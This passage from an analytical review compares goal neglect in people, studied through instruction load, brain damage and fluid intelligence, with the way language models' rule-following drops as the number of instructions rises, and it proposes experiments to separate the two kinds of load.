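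The other sub-task may still matter a little. In the combined data, its complexity had a small but significant effect on the ordinary trials, those without a dot, and Bhandari and Duncan say only that complexity in the same sub-task matters more. Of the 48 worst failures in the second experiment, 17 also involved responding to the critical cue with a rule from the other sub-task or from an earlier task. Another 20 involved confusing the critical cue with the ordinary one, and only 6 involved plainly ignoring the cue. "Neglect" in this task is therefore often a mix-up between rules rather than the simple omission seen in the letter task.

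A more serious difficulty is that people with a complex sub-task had to apply the extra rules as well as learn them, so they also had more to do. Bhandari and Duncan addressed this by including blocks in which half the trials of a complex sub-task appeared in simple form, with a single picture and nothing to choose. If the extra work were causing the errors, people should have done better on those trials. In the first experiment, accuracy on critical trials was 84.0 per cent in simple form and 81.4 per cent in complex form, and in the second it was 81.5 and 79.7 per cent. Neither difference was significant, though both were in the direction expected if execution load had a slight effect.

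This check is less conclusive than it looks because people settled into a way of responding within roughly the first ten trials and mostly kept to it. Someone who adopted a wrong response while struggling with complex trials might keep making it on simple ones, so the simplified trials could miss an early effect of the extra work. The experiments with cancelled rules avoid this problem because the extra rule never applied in the main task.

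### Why a separate rule can still interfere

These results seem to conflict. If rules in a separate sub-task are harmless, learning to add up bare digits should not have made people worse at comparing coloured shapes in the 2008 experiment, since the two seem to be separate tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the jobs were not separate enough. Bare digits and framed digits both appear in pairs, so a person looking at a pair has to work out which rules apply. Biondo's extra rule also involved facial expressions, and people answered with the same buttons they used for the main judgment. Bhandari and Duncan's sub-tasks shared a layout, but a person who saw a motorbike could immediately tell that the rules about books did not apply. Bhandari and Duncan themselves suggest that the pictures may have helped people recall the right set of rules.

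That explanation fits the data, but it is post hoc. None of these experiments defined in advance what makes two rules part of the same sub-task. Without that definition, the explanation can fit almost any result, because an extra rule can be assigned to the same sub-task if it does harm and to a different one if it doesn't.

In three experiments with 151 younger and 92 older adults, Iveson and colleagues gave people three, four or five instructions for the letter-monitoring task. The extra instructions included reporting only capital letters and ignoring anything in red. In two of the experiments, nothing on the screen ever required the extra instructions, while in the third some lower-case letters did appear. The number of instructions did not predict neglect in either age group.

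Iveson and colleagues conclude that people are limited by competition between overlapping rules and that the number of rules matters little. In the 2008 experiment with letters and numbers, people had to keep two similar sets of instructions apart, whereas "ignore red letters" does not compete with "a plus sign means right". This reading is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Bhandari and Duncan's results. Choosing between a car and a motorbike does not compete with the rule about the dot either, yet it made people worse at following that rule. By most definitions, the instructions about capitals and plus signs belong to the same sub-task, since both concern a single stream of characters.

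The null result is also less informative for the younger adults than for the older ones. The younger adults had an average IQ of 120 on the Culture Fair and neglected the sign so rarely that they had little room to improve, while the older adults averaged 97. However, the added instructions were short, and the one about capitals is so easy to obey that it may hardly have added to the load. Iveson and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect the size of the one reported in 2008, so they could have missed a smaller one.

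Rules that closely resemble each other are a better test of the competition account. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) used rules that all had the same form. Before each run in a brain scanner, people memorised either two or four pairings of a geometric figure with a picture. A figure then appeared, followed by a series of pictures at one per second, and the person had to press a key on seeing the picture paired with that figure. After 29 seconds a new figure appeared, and a different pairing might apply. However many pairings people had memorised, they only had to look for one picture at a time.

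The 36 people analysed missed targets more often when they had four pairings to remember (F(1,34) = 10.71, p = .002), and this increase was mostly among those with lower fluid intelligence. In these runs, the multiple-demand network also responded less strongly to targets and to lures, which were pictures that belonged to another pairing, but not to the figures themselves or to irrelevant pictures. Tschentscher and colleagues suggest that people had trouble giving priority to the current rule. If the larger rule set had simply made them work harder, one might expect more activity.

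This supports the idea that instruction load matters when the demands of the moment are constant, but the errors were not goal neglect in the usual sense. People made them on only 1 to 4 per cent of occasions. The analysis also left out any 29-second stretch in which a person ignored both targets or responded at least as often to the wrong picture, and those stretches were the closest thing to neglecting a rule. The two extra pairings were not entirely inactive either, because each applied for 15 seconds at the beginning of half the run. Tschentscher and colleagues excluded these periods from the main comparison, but people had still used the rules recently.

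### When the demands of the moment do matter

Execution load can affect neglect, and Biondo found one way of changing it that had a large effect. In the face task, some of the cues to switch rules resembled the rule they stood for, and others did not. Biondo calls the first kind transparent. For example, an arrow pointing right is a more transparent cue for "watch the right side" than a plus sign is.

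People neglected the less transparent cues far more than the transparent ones. In the group that had learned the extra rule without using it, the median person neglected 5 less transparent cues and 1 transparent cue. In the group that used the rule, the medians were 8 and 1.5. The experiment with black rectangles showed the same pattern. Everyone had heard the same instructions and saw both kinds of cue, so the total instruction load was the same for both.

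Biondo tentatively concludes that difficulty during the task increases neglect only when it is closely tied to the moment when the neglected rule applies. The rectangles made expressions harder to read but did little to hide the cues or interfere with the judgments the cues called for. An obscure cue, by contrast, makes it harder to notice that there is something to remember. This may also be partly an effect of instruction, because a person has to learn what an obscure cue means from the instructions, while a transparent cue makes some of its meaning clear. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. People can also neglect transparent cues, as they did in one of the 2008 experiments with arrows that appeared briefly on the screen.

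The kind of response also matters. In *Involvement of Spearman's g in conceptualisation versus execution of complex tasks*, Carroll and Bright (2016) gave 69 adults aged 57 to 72 a version of the feature-match task. Everyone pressed a key when two shapes matched in colour or form. On double matches, one group had to do nothing, while the other had to press the key and say "double". The instructions were about equally complex, but the group that had to do nothing got 65 per cent of the double matches wrong, compared with 34 per cent in the other group.

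Pressing a key for a double match was also the typical error in the 2008 feature-match experiment, so some of what Duncan and his colleagues called neglect was probably a failure to hold back a habitual response. But that failure can't explain why the group with the extra rule did worse, because both groups had to hold back equally often.

Carroll and Bright's participants also seem to have made a different sort of error. Unlike the frontal patients in the letter task, they typically exclaimed as soon as they pressed the key, which suggests that they had the rule in mind but were too late to stop themselves. In a later experiment by Carroll and Bright, most people who had held back on one double match still pressed on another, whereas neglect in the letter task rarely returned after a success.

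In that later experiment, Carroll and Bright gave 100 adults the same instructions, worded as two rules for half of them and as four for the rest. For instance, "Respond to items that match in colour or in shape" became one rule about colour and another about shape. The error rate on double matches was 40 per cent with two rules and 43 per cent with four, a difference that disappeared after adjusting for fluid intelligence. So splitting a sentence in two does not by itself increase neglect, although the wording did affect how closely errors correlated with fluid intelligence. Instruction load has to mean how much people must distinguish and decide, rather than how many rules they are given.

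The other result is evidence against the view that neglect depends only on how much was instructed. Each person did one set of trials with double matches and one without, after hearing the same rules. When double matches were present, the two-rule group missed 20 per cent of the ordinary single matches, compared with 13 per cent without them, and the four-rule group missed 20 per cent, compared with 11. Including double matches changed the demands of the task but not the instructions, and performance on another rule got worse. These were scattered misses rather than complete neglect of a rule, but a test that counted every broken rule as neglect would have included them.

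The remaining possible cause of neglect is speed. When Iveson and colleagues shortened the gap between letter pairs from 200 to 160 milliseconds, older adults neglected the sign more often, but younger adults did not. Age could partly explain this result, because the older adults who did the faster version were about six years older on average than those who did the slower one, and neglect increased with age in the earlier experiments. Bhandari and Duncan's participants had plenty of time and still neglected rules, so time pressure is not necessary for neglect, but it may well make neglect worse in people who are slow to respond.

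### The missing experiment on frontal patients

All of these experiments tested healthy people. No published study appears to have taught frontal patients a rule, cancelled it, and compared them with patients who never learned it. Biondo's 2017 review reports the effect only in healthy adults and children. The letter-monitoring task was originally for people with frontal damage, according to *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, but the researchers who varied its instruction load tested healthy participants.

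Frontal patients fail the same letter task that healthy people fail, and healthy people fail it more when they have heard more instructions beforehand. The claim that frontal patients neglect rules because of instruction load is an inference from these two findings, and the inference is sound only if both groups fail for the same reason.

Luria's patients give some reason to doubt that neglect depends on load. The office worker in Moscow failed to make a single tap, which is about as light a load as an instruction can impose. She had more trouble with compound instructions than with simple commands, but a compound instruction gives a person more to do as well as more to remember. Either severe damage leaves so little capacity that one rule can be too many, or it causes a failure unrelated to load. The second possibility would fit Stuss's view that different frontal regions do different jobs.

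A fairly simple experiment could decide between these. It would give frontal patients and healthy people of similar fluid intelligence the three feature-match rules, with or without the cancelled addition rule. The task would have to be easy enough for most patients to manage the three-rule version. Most of the patients in the early study failed the letter task, and on a task that hard an extra rule could hardly lower their scores further.

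### A version that can be tested on a model

The claim that neglect depends on instruction load rather than execution load is too loose to test on a language model, because almost any model will do worse with enough added text or a hard enough task. The human results suggest a narrower prediction about one critical rule and four conditions.

Let $N_0$ be the rate at which a person or model neglects the critical rule when the instructions contain only rules in current use. Let $N_{\text{same}}$ be the rate after adding inactive rules to the same sub-task, and $N_{\text{other}}$ the rate after adding equally many inactive rules to a different one. Let $N_{\text{exec}}$ be the rate with the original instructions and harder work. The signature is then:

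$$N_{\text{same}} > N_0, \qquad N_{\text{same}} > N_{\text{other}}, \qquad N_{\text{exec}} \approx N_0$$

$N_{\text{other}}$ may be slightly higher than $N_0$, since Bhandari and Duncan found a small effect of this kind on ordinary trials.

For the support chatbot, the critical rule could be that answers about routers must not contain numbered lists. An inactive rule in the same sub-task might say that answers about routers should quote the warranty period if the customer is a business. A notice would then say that there are no business customers today. The matching rule in another sub-task would say the same about answers to billing questions. To increase execution load, the experimenter would keep the instructions the same and have the customer ask about a more complicated router problem.

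Several details decide whether the result means anything:

- The experimenter has to say beforehand which rules share a sub-task. A workable definition is that two rules share one if they apply to the same kind of input, as all the rules about vehicles did.
- The harder work must leave the cue for the critical rule, and the response it requires, as they were. Biondo's obscure cues and Carroll and Bright's held-back responses show how much either can matter.
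- The harder work must also measurably lower performance on something else. Otherwise a flat $N_{\text{exec}}$ shows only that the work was not harder, as with Biondo's three-photograph trials.
- The score should count only occasions when the critical rule applied, and should separate a rule that the model breaks nearly every time from one that it breaks now and then.

The human evidence for this pattern comes from two kinds of experiment. One kind kept the extra rules inactive but didn't vary which sub-task they belonged to. In the other, Bhandari and Duncan varied the sub-task, but people had to use the extra rules. No experiment described here varied the sub-task while keeping the extra rules inactive, so $N_{\text{same}} > N_{\text{other}}$ is still a prediction for people in that case. If a model showed the full pattern, we would need to run the same test on people before concluding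 that people and the model match.

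## In language models, does neglect depend on how much was instructed or on how much must be done?

Language models break each rule more often when a prompt contains more rules. In nearly all of the experiments, though, the extra rules also gave the model more to do, so either the number of instructions or the amount of work could be responsible. The experiment that comes closest to separating the two tested a small model from 2024, and its results do not match the human pattern. Lengthening the list of rules hurt performance somewhat, but making the model apply rules to one word after another hurt it far more.

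### How many rules models can follow

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested 20 models with between 10 and 500 rules. Their test, IFScale, asks for a business report that contains a list of given words, and each word counts as one rule. A program searches the report for the exact words, and the share it finds is the per-rule accuracy. The models were all available by mid-2025, and their accuracy declined in three ways:

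- Some stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then fell quickly. OpenAI's o3 included 97.8 per cent of 250 words but 62.8 per cent of 500.
- Others declined steadily. GPT-4.1 included 95.4 per cent of 100 words, 74.0 per cent of 250 and 48.9 per cent of 500.
- The weakest fell steeply at first and then levelled off. GPT-4o included 94.0 per cent of 10 words, 49.0 per cent of 100 and 15.4 per cent of 500.

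The best model at 500 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9 per cent of them.

These limits are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 blog post by a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, describes a rerun with newer models. These included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 and kept adding rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of them up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, so the thresholds are rough. But three of the older models gave much the same curves as before in Arize's setup, which suggests the improvement is real. The newer models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so later ones may do better still.

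How many rules a model can follow depends heavily on the kind of rule. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules for a short piece of writing, such as using exactly three paragraphs or never repeating a word. The best model, GPT-5.5, obeyed only 79.8 per cent of these rules on average, compared with 99 per cent of Arize's 5,000. Accuracy fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about including or avoiding particular words. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of instruction load for models. The same was true for Carroll and Bright's participants, who made about as many errors whether the same instructions came as two rules or four.

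### Why perfect responses disappear

The perfect-response rate, the share of replies that obey every rule, declines most steeply. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen) write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Sonnet 5 gave a perfect response 94 per cent of the time with 10 rules, 75 per cent with 20 and 24 per cent with 40. With 80 rules, it never did, and no other model exceeded 2 per cent. The rate fell sharply at the same number of rules whether they were in plain text, prose, a bulleted list or a table.

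Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose an experimenter gives a model $m$ prompts with $n$ rules each, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if reply $i$ obeys rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are then:

$$\text{per-rule accuracy} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}, \qquad \text{perfect-response rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

The product for a reply is 0 if any rule fails. If a model obeys each rule with probability $p$ and its failures are independent, it will obey all $n$ rules with probability $p^n$. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on each rule will therefore obey all 10 rules in a short list about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), but all 80 in a long list only 1.7 per cent of the time (0.95⁸⁰), even though it is equally likely to obey any given rule in either list. A collapse in perfect responses therefore doesn't show that rules compete.

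The same arithmetic can create an apparent fixed capacity in a model that has no store to fill up. Vasileva defines a model's limit as the number of rules at which fewer than half of its responses are perfect, and concludes that models become unreliable beyond five or six rules. Vasileva notes that this is close to some estimates of how many items people can hold in working memory, without claiming a shared mechanism. But a model that obeys each rule 90 per cent of the time, however many there are, will fall below half at 7 rules, and one with 99 per cent accuracy will do so at 69.

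In practice, per-rule accuracy also falls as the number of rules grows. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built a test called ManyIFEval, which keeps 216 writing tasks the same while adding up to ten compatible rules. They ran it on ten models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o obeyed a single rule 94 per cent of the time, but obeyed all the rules in 57 per cent of replies with five rules and 21 per cent with ten. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that GPT-4o's per-rule accuracy fell from 94 per cent with one rule to 85 per cent with ten.

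If accuracy on each rule had stayed at 94 per cent, GPT-4o would have obeyed all ten rules in about 54 per cent of replies. At 85 per cent accuracy, the expected figure is 20 per cent, which is very close to the actual result. The greater number of chances to fail therefore explains a little over half of the fall in perfect replies, and lower accuracy on each rule explains the rest. These figures depend on using a program to check each rule. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies instead, it passed 66 per cent of those with ten rules.

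Eliav's results support the same conclusion. If Sonnet 5 had obeyed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have given perfect responses about 77 per cent of the time instead of 24 per cent. The added rules should have been easier than average, because they only required or banned single words. Every prompt contained the same five other rules, about the essay's length, its number of paragraphs, its first word, its last sentence and exclamation marks. Eliav found the same collapse by the time prompts reached 80 rules when counting only these five, so adding rules made the models worse at following the original ones.

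Vasileva nevertheless argues that the rules do not interfere with each other. Within each model, failing one rule was only weakly correlated with failing another (0.067 on average), and the strongest correlations were between rules that depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. But average accuracy per rule fell from about 72 per cent with one rule to 41 per cent with eight, which weak correlations don't explain. Adding rules can make every failure more likely even if failures are uncorrelated among prompts with eight rules. A crowded task model could produce this pattern by weakening every rule a little.

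The averages across Vasileva's models also hide large differences between them. If every model had obeyed each of eight rules 41 per cent of the time, independently, fewer than one response in a thousand would have followed all eight. The actual rate was 5.7 per cent, because the strongest models succeeded far more often than the average. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each model.

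### More rules also mean more work

In these experiments, the model had to carry out nearly every rule it received, so instruction load and execution load rose together. Sometimes one rule made another harder to obey. For example, Eliav's essays had to stay within a range of lengths, which is harder when they must also include dozens of specific words.

Harada and colleagues also tested up to six rules about programming style, including a limit of 79 characters per line. Kutomanov reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the limit 97 per cent of the time when it was the only rule and 2 per cent of the time when all six applied. This drop may not reflect neglect, because another rule was to include a standard software licence, which has long lines, and the model may have copied it in its usual layout.

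In IFScale, some models may have failed because they stopped writing too early. GPT-4o took 9.3 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 13.2 seconds to write one with 500, so it probably made the report only a little longer. Claude 3.5 Haiku took about the same time for both and included 8.5 per cent of the 500 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 17 seconds to 72 and included 52.7 per cent. A tendency to write reports of a certain length would explain why the first two models did so badly, even if they had not lost track of any instructions. Jaroslawicz and colleagues noticed the same constraint in o3, which wrote only about 1,500 tokens when given 500 required words, so roughly every third word had to be one from the list.

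Limits on output can also cut off a model that reasons at length before it replies. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to second place among Vasileva's 15 models when the limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle five rules instead of three with a higher limit. More rules give such a model more to reason about, so a tight limit produces failures that look like lost rules. Arize found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was given more than 5,000 rules, it sometimes used its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

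Conflicting rules and extra text also complicate the results of *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 20 rules, drawn at random from a set of 22. As the number of rules rose from one to 20, per-rule accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to 60 per cent for Sonnet, 43 per cent for Gemini and 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini. But the researchers kept contradictory rules, because real prompts contain them too. A rule to reply in JSON, a data format, was incompatible with nine of the others, so some failures were unavoidable.

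Anand and Chattaraj also padded the 20-rule prompts with extra tokens, the closest these studies come to adding neutral text. Padding made little difference to GPT-5-mini (20 to 21 per cent) or Gemini (45 to 48 per cent), but it lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 63 to 49 per cent. Extra text might therefore lower accuracy even when no rules are added. However, sorting the 20 rules by category also lowered Sonnet's accuracy, to 50 per cent, so the drop with padding may have come from a change in layout rather than from length. The comparison also doesn't test the same padding on a short list of rules.

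### Longer lists and denser work

Kutomanov designed a task in which the rules cannot interfere with each other. Each rule requires the model to replace one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", throughout a text made of random nouns, which has no meaning to preserve. Kutomanov gave 2,958 of these texts, each with between 1 and 256 rules, to GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024. In total, the model had 642,430 words to replace.

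The design makes it possible to change the number of rules without changing the number of replacements. Let $m$ be the number of rules, $D$ the number of different words in the text and $n$ the number of times each one appears. The text is then $v = Dn$ words long, and the replacement density, the share of words the model has to replace, is $p = m/D$. The total number of replacements is:

$$mn = \frac{m}{D} \times Dn = pv$$

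At a fixed length and density, adding rules only makes each rule apply less often. A 640-word text with a density of one eighth requires 80 replacements, whether 8 rules apply ten times each or 16 rules apply five times each. The estimated effect of $m$ is therefore close to an effect of instruction load alone.

That effect was real but modest. Kutomanov found that each doubling of the list lowered the log odds of a correct replacement (the logarithm of the chance of a correct replacement divided by the chance of a wrong one) by 0.43, give or take 0.10. A model that gets 95 per cent of replacements right with 8 rules would get about 92.5 per cent right with 16 rules and about 84 per cent with 64. Models also did slightly worse on rules late in a long list.

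The density of replacements mattered much more. Going from very few replacements to replacing every word lowered the log odds by 9.35, enough to reduce a 99.99 per cent chance of success to 50 per cent. With eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, but nearly all of them right when the text contained 64 different words, even though that text was longer.

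Kutomanov estimates that, when the other demands are as light as possible, GPT-4o mini can handle about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95 per cent of replacements correctly. At full density the estimate falls to 18 or 19. If the limit were on how many rules the model could store, adding more work shouldn't halve it.

Every rule in Kutomanov's lists applied somewhere in the text, so the experiment does not test inactive rules. This limits the comparison with Duncan's group, whose findings in people seem nearly the reverse. They found that unused rules increased neglect and harder work mostly did not. In Kutomanov's experiment, a longer list could have an effect because there are more rules to choose between at each replacement. That makes the task more like the one Tschentscher and colleagues used, in which people memorised two or four pairings and used one at a time, than like the experiments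 with a cancelled rule.

The estimates also depend on a statistical model that adds separate effects of list length and density. The two tend to rise together in the data (their estimated effects have a correlation of 0.45), and density is even more closely tied to text length (0.76), since only a long text can have a very low density. Kutomanov had already found that the effects of text length and a word's position do not simply add up, and had to estimate them jointly. The same could be true of list length and density. Still, their effects differ so much that a modest error in separating them would probably not change which is larger.

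It is harder to say what density measures. Kutomanov suggests that the model can only apply rules at a limited rate, which would make density mostly a measure of execution load. The model may instead lose its place. When it copies a text, the words it has just written match words in the original and help it find the next one. If it has replaced every word, nothing it has written matches. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, but numbering the lines or words in the text could. This would help a model that had lost its place but would do little for one that applies rules too slowly.

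### A harder main task

The other way to separate the two loads is to keep the rule the same and give the model more to do. Mittal did this by adding questions to a writing task that had one formatting rule. The figures below are the percentages of replies that followed the rule.

| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| One trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
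| One multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |

Asking for solutions to five maths problems lowered compliance by 17 to 20 percentage points in every model. Execution load may explain the drop, but the request is also an instruction, so it raises instruction load as well. It also makes the reply longer and leaves unclear whether the rule covers the new material. Compliance didn't fall steadily as the number of problems rose, since DeepSeek and Llama both did better with three problems than with one.

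The single-question rows test difficulty more fairly because the number of requests stays the same. Replacing a trivia question with a maths problem made o4-mini slightly more compliant, but lowered DeepSeek's compliance by 4.5 points and Llama's by 5.9. This effect is small and inconsistent, which is closer to the human result than Mittal's headline figures are.

It isn't clear that the maths was harder, though. When the questions were asked on their own, o4-mini and Llama answered more of the maths problems correctly than the trivia questions, and DeepSeek only slightly fewer. All three models made the most mistakes on the multiple-choice questions. Compared with trivia, the multiple-choice questions lowered compliance by 0.2 points in o4-mini, 1.6 in Llama and 5.6 in DeepSeek. Each figure comes from the same 90 writing prompts, run three times with different questions, so differences of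 a few points could easily be noise.

Mittal also tried making the rule more prominent, and compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent with every kind of added work. The new prompts put the rule under a heading in capitals and ended with a general reminder to follow the formatting instructions above, without repeating the rule itself. But they also left out the original writing task, so the model no longer had to divide its reply between two jobs or decide which of them the rule covered. Every score was higher than the same model's score with no added question, so the changes must have done more than undo the effect of the extra work. The result is therefore not strong evidence that models lose track of a rule and that a reminder restores it.

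The load may also affect the main task. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy at maths fell from 93 to 27 per cent when it had to follow a formatting rule, but the first score is for single problems without a rule and the second is for sets of three problems with a rule. Accuracy on sets of five was 54 per cent, so load alone does not explain the low score on sets of three. There is no score for sets of three without a rule, so the effect of the rule is unknown.

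### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave a model a rule, told it the rule was inactive and measured how well it followed the others. That comparison made the human results informative, and it would be easy to run with the support chatbot. The critical rule would again be the ban on numbered lists in answers about routers. The added rules would again apply only to business customers, so a notice about today's customers could make them active or inactive.

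The baseline prompt would contain the critical rule and three others, all in force. The experimenter would then compare it with longer prompts that add one of the following:

- Sixteen rules about router answers, all inactive.
- Sixteen similar rules about answers to billing questions, all inactive.
- The sixteen rules about router answers, all active.
- A few paragraphs of company history, as long as the sixteen rules.

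The customer would ask the same question about a router each time, and the experimenter would record only whether the answer contained a numbered list. The perfect-response rate would be useless here because it would drop in the third case even if the model followed the critical rule as often as before.

Three explanations predict different changes from the baseline:

| Added to the prompt | Task-model limit | Distraction by text | Long-output error |
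|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive rules, same sub-task | More neglect | More neglect | No change |
| Inactive rules, separate sub-task | Little or no change | More neglect | No change |
| Active rules, same sub-task | About as much neglect as with inactive rules | About as much neglect as with neutral text | More neglect if replies get longer |
| Neutral text | No change | More neglect | No change |

The task-model column follows the human results, in which Biondo found no detectable difference between people who learned an extra rule and people who also used it. If only active rules did harm, even in replies of the same length, the likely cause would be execution load, and the model would differ from people on the most distinctive of the four criteria. If inactive router rules did harm but inactive billing rules and company history did not, that would be the best evidence for a similar limit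 in models and people.

The notice is itself an instruction, and a model may fail to apply it. If the chatbot quotes a warranty period that only business customers should see, it has applied an inactive rule, and the experimenter should count that error separately. Conditional rules don't need a notice. For example, "If the customer mentions a refund, give the reference number" stays inactive unless the customer mentions a refund. In an agent, descriptions of tools that the task doesn't require could serve the same purpose.

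The position of the critical rule should also be controlled. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that with 150 to 200 rules, models broke those in the last third of the list noticeably more often than those in the first third. Adding rules above the critical one moves it down the list, while adding them below moves it further from the customer's question. The simplest solution is to add them above in half the trials and below in the other half, then check that the results agree. The output limit should be high enough that no model runs out of room while reasoning.

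Recent models may follow the critical rule almost every time, which would hide any effect, much as the younger adults in Iveson and colleagues' study rarely neglected the sign. The experimenter would need a rule that the model breaks perhaps 10 per cent of the time at baseline. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level, the experiment would need about 700 prompts in each condition. That would be a very large experiment with people, but it is easy to run with a model.

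These should be 700 different prompts rather than a few prompts run many times. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one perfect response rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, the share should have risen by more than 50 points, but the models tended to repeat the same failure.

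## Does neglect track general ability, across people and across models?

People with low fluid intelligence have more trouble following a new set of rules, and fluid intelligence is more closely linked to this ability than to scores on most memory tests. Models that do well on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, also tend to follow instructions better. The finding about models is weak evidence that they share a limit with people, because models have improved at almost everything together.

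### New rules and fluid intelligence

In the most informative human study, Duncan and colleagues (2012) taught 88 adults two tasks of five rules each. They picked people aged 19 to 65 whose Culture Fair scores varied widely, from 76 to 139 with an average of 103. One task used photographs of animals with a pair of squares or circles between them, and the other used coloured shapes and clusters of dots. The display determined which rule applied, and so which key to press. People saw each rule for 30 seconds and answered questions about all five until they made no mistakes. They then had just over two seconds to respond to each display.

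People got an average of 56 per cent of trials right across the ten rules, and their scores correlated with the Culture Fair at 0.57. Leaving out the rules that a person could not describe afterwards did not change the correlation, and adjusting for age raised it to 0.59.

We can't conclude much from the correlation of 0.57 alone, because even a test with hardly any instructions can correlate with intelligence almost as closely. One example is inspection time, the shortest glimpse someone needs to judge which of two lines is longer. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) puts its correlation with IQ at around 0.5.

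The more important question is whether the rule tasks correlate more closely with fluid intelligence than other demanding tests do. The comparison has to be made within one group of people, because the size of a correlation depends on how much people in a sample differ. Duncan and colleagues therefore gave everyone four memory tests in the same session. In digit span, people repeated lists of numbers, and in spatial span they touched a series of cubes in the order the experimenter had touched them. In operation span, they remembered words while checking sums. In the visual test, they saw an array of coloured dots for 150 milliseconds, then judged whether one dot had kept its colour.

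| Test | Correlation with Culture Fair | Reliability of the test | Correlation corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rules | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Spatial span | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Digit span | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Visual short-term memory | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Operation span | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The rule score correlated significantly more strongly with the Culture Fair test than digit span, operation span or visual memory did (p < .05, one-tailed). Its correlation was not significantly stronger than spatial span's (p = .11).

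The last column of the table makes that lead look smaller still. Part of any test score is chance, which lowers its correlation with everything else. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

The published reliability of the Culture Fair is 0.87. Duncan and colleagues corrected only the rule score for unreliability, but the same formula works for the other tests. Spatial span was by far the least reliable and gains the most from the correction, so the gap between it and the rule score shrinks from 0.12 to less than 0.05. This is awkward for the theory, because the spatial span task, touching cubes in order, takes almost no explaining. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people with high fluid intelligence may be better at noticing patterns in the sequence,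 which would make spatial span partly a test of organising new material.

The rule score also measures accuracy rather than neglect, since it counts slow responses and occasional slips along with rules that a person ignored completely. Psychologists disagree about what general intelligence consists of. Anderson describes two main candidates, speed of processing and executive control, and either would help someone who has two seconds to pick the right rule and apply it. The correlation therefore fits a crowded task model, but it fits other explanations too.

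### What brain damage adds

If following new rules depends on the same brain regions as fluid intelligence, damage to those regions should harm both. Woolgar and colleagues found that fluid intelligence falls after damage to the multiple-demand network, which supports the intelligence half of this prediction.

In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012) measured both abilities in 182 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War, but did not test for goal neglect. They divided the brain scans into small cubes and, for each cube, compared the scores of men with and without damage there. Low scores for general intelligence and for executive function were both associated with damage to a network in the left frontal and parietal lobes and the fibres that connect them. The two scores correlated at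 0.87, so they shared 76 per cent of their variance.

The executive tests included sorting cards and listing words, which frontal patients often do badly. But the intelligence score came from the Wechsler scale, which Duncan considers a poor guide to what frontal patients have lost. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* raises the same objection to similar work. It also criticises a related study of veterans by Barbey's group for not modelling the diffuse damage that head injuries do to nerve fibres. Other results conflict with the lesion evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Tranel and colleagues that found no association between frontal lesions and losses on Matrix Reasoning, one of the Wechsler subtests.

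Roca and colleagues examined which deficits remain in frontal patients after accounting for their lower fluid intelligence. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, by the same group, reports that differences between patients and healthy people disappeared on card sorting, verbal fluency (listing words that fit a category or start with a given letter) and part B of the Trail Making Test (joining numbers and letters alternately), but remained on multitasking tests. Multitasking tests require a person to hold on to a higher goal while working on smaller ones, which sounds a lot like what fails in goal neglect. It isn't clear which of these two sets of tests the letter-monitoring task belongs with.

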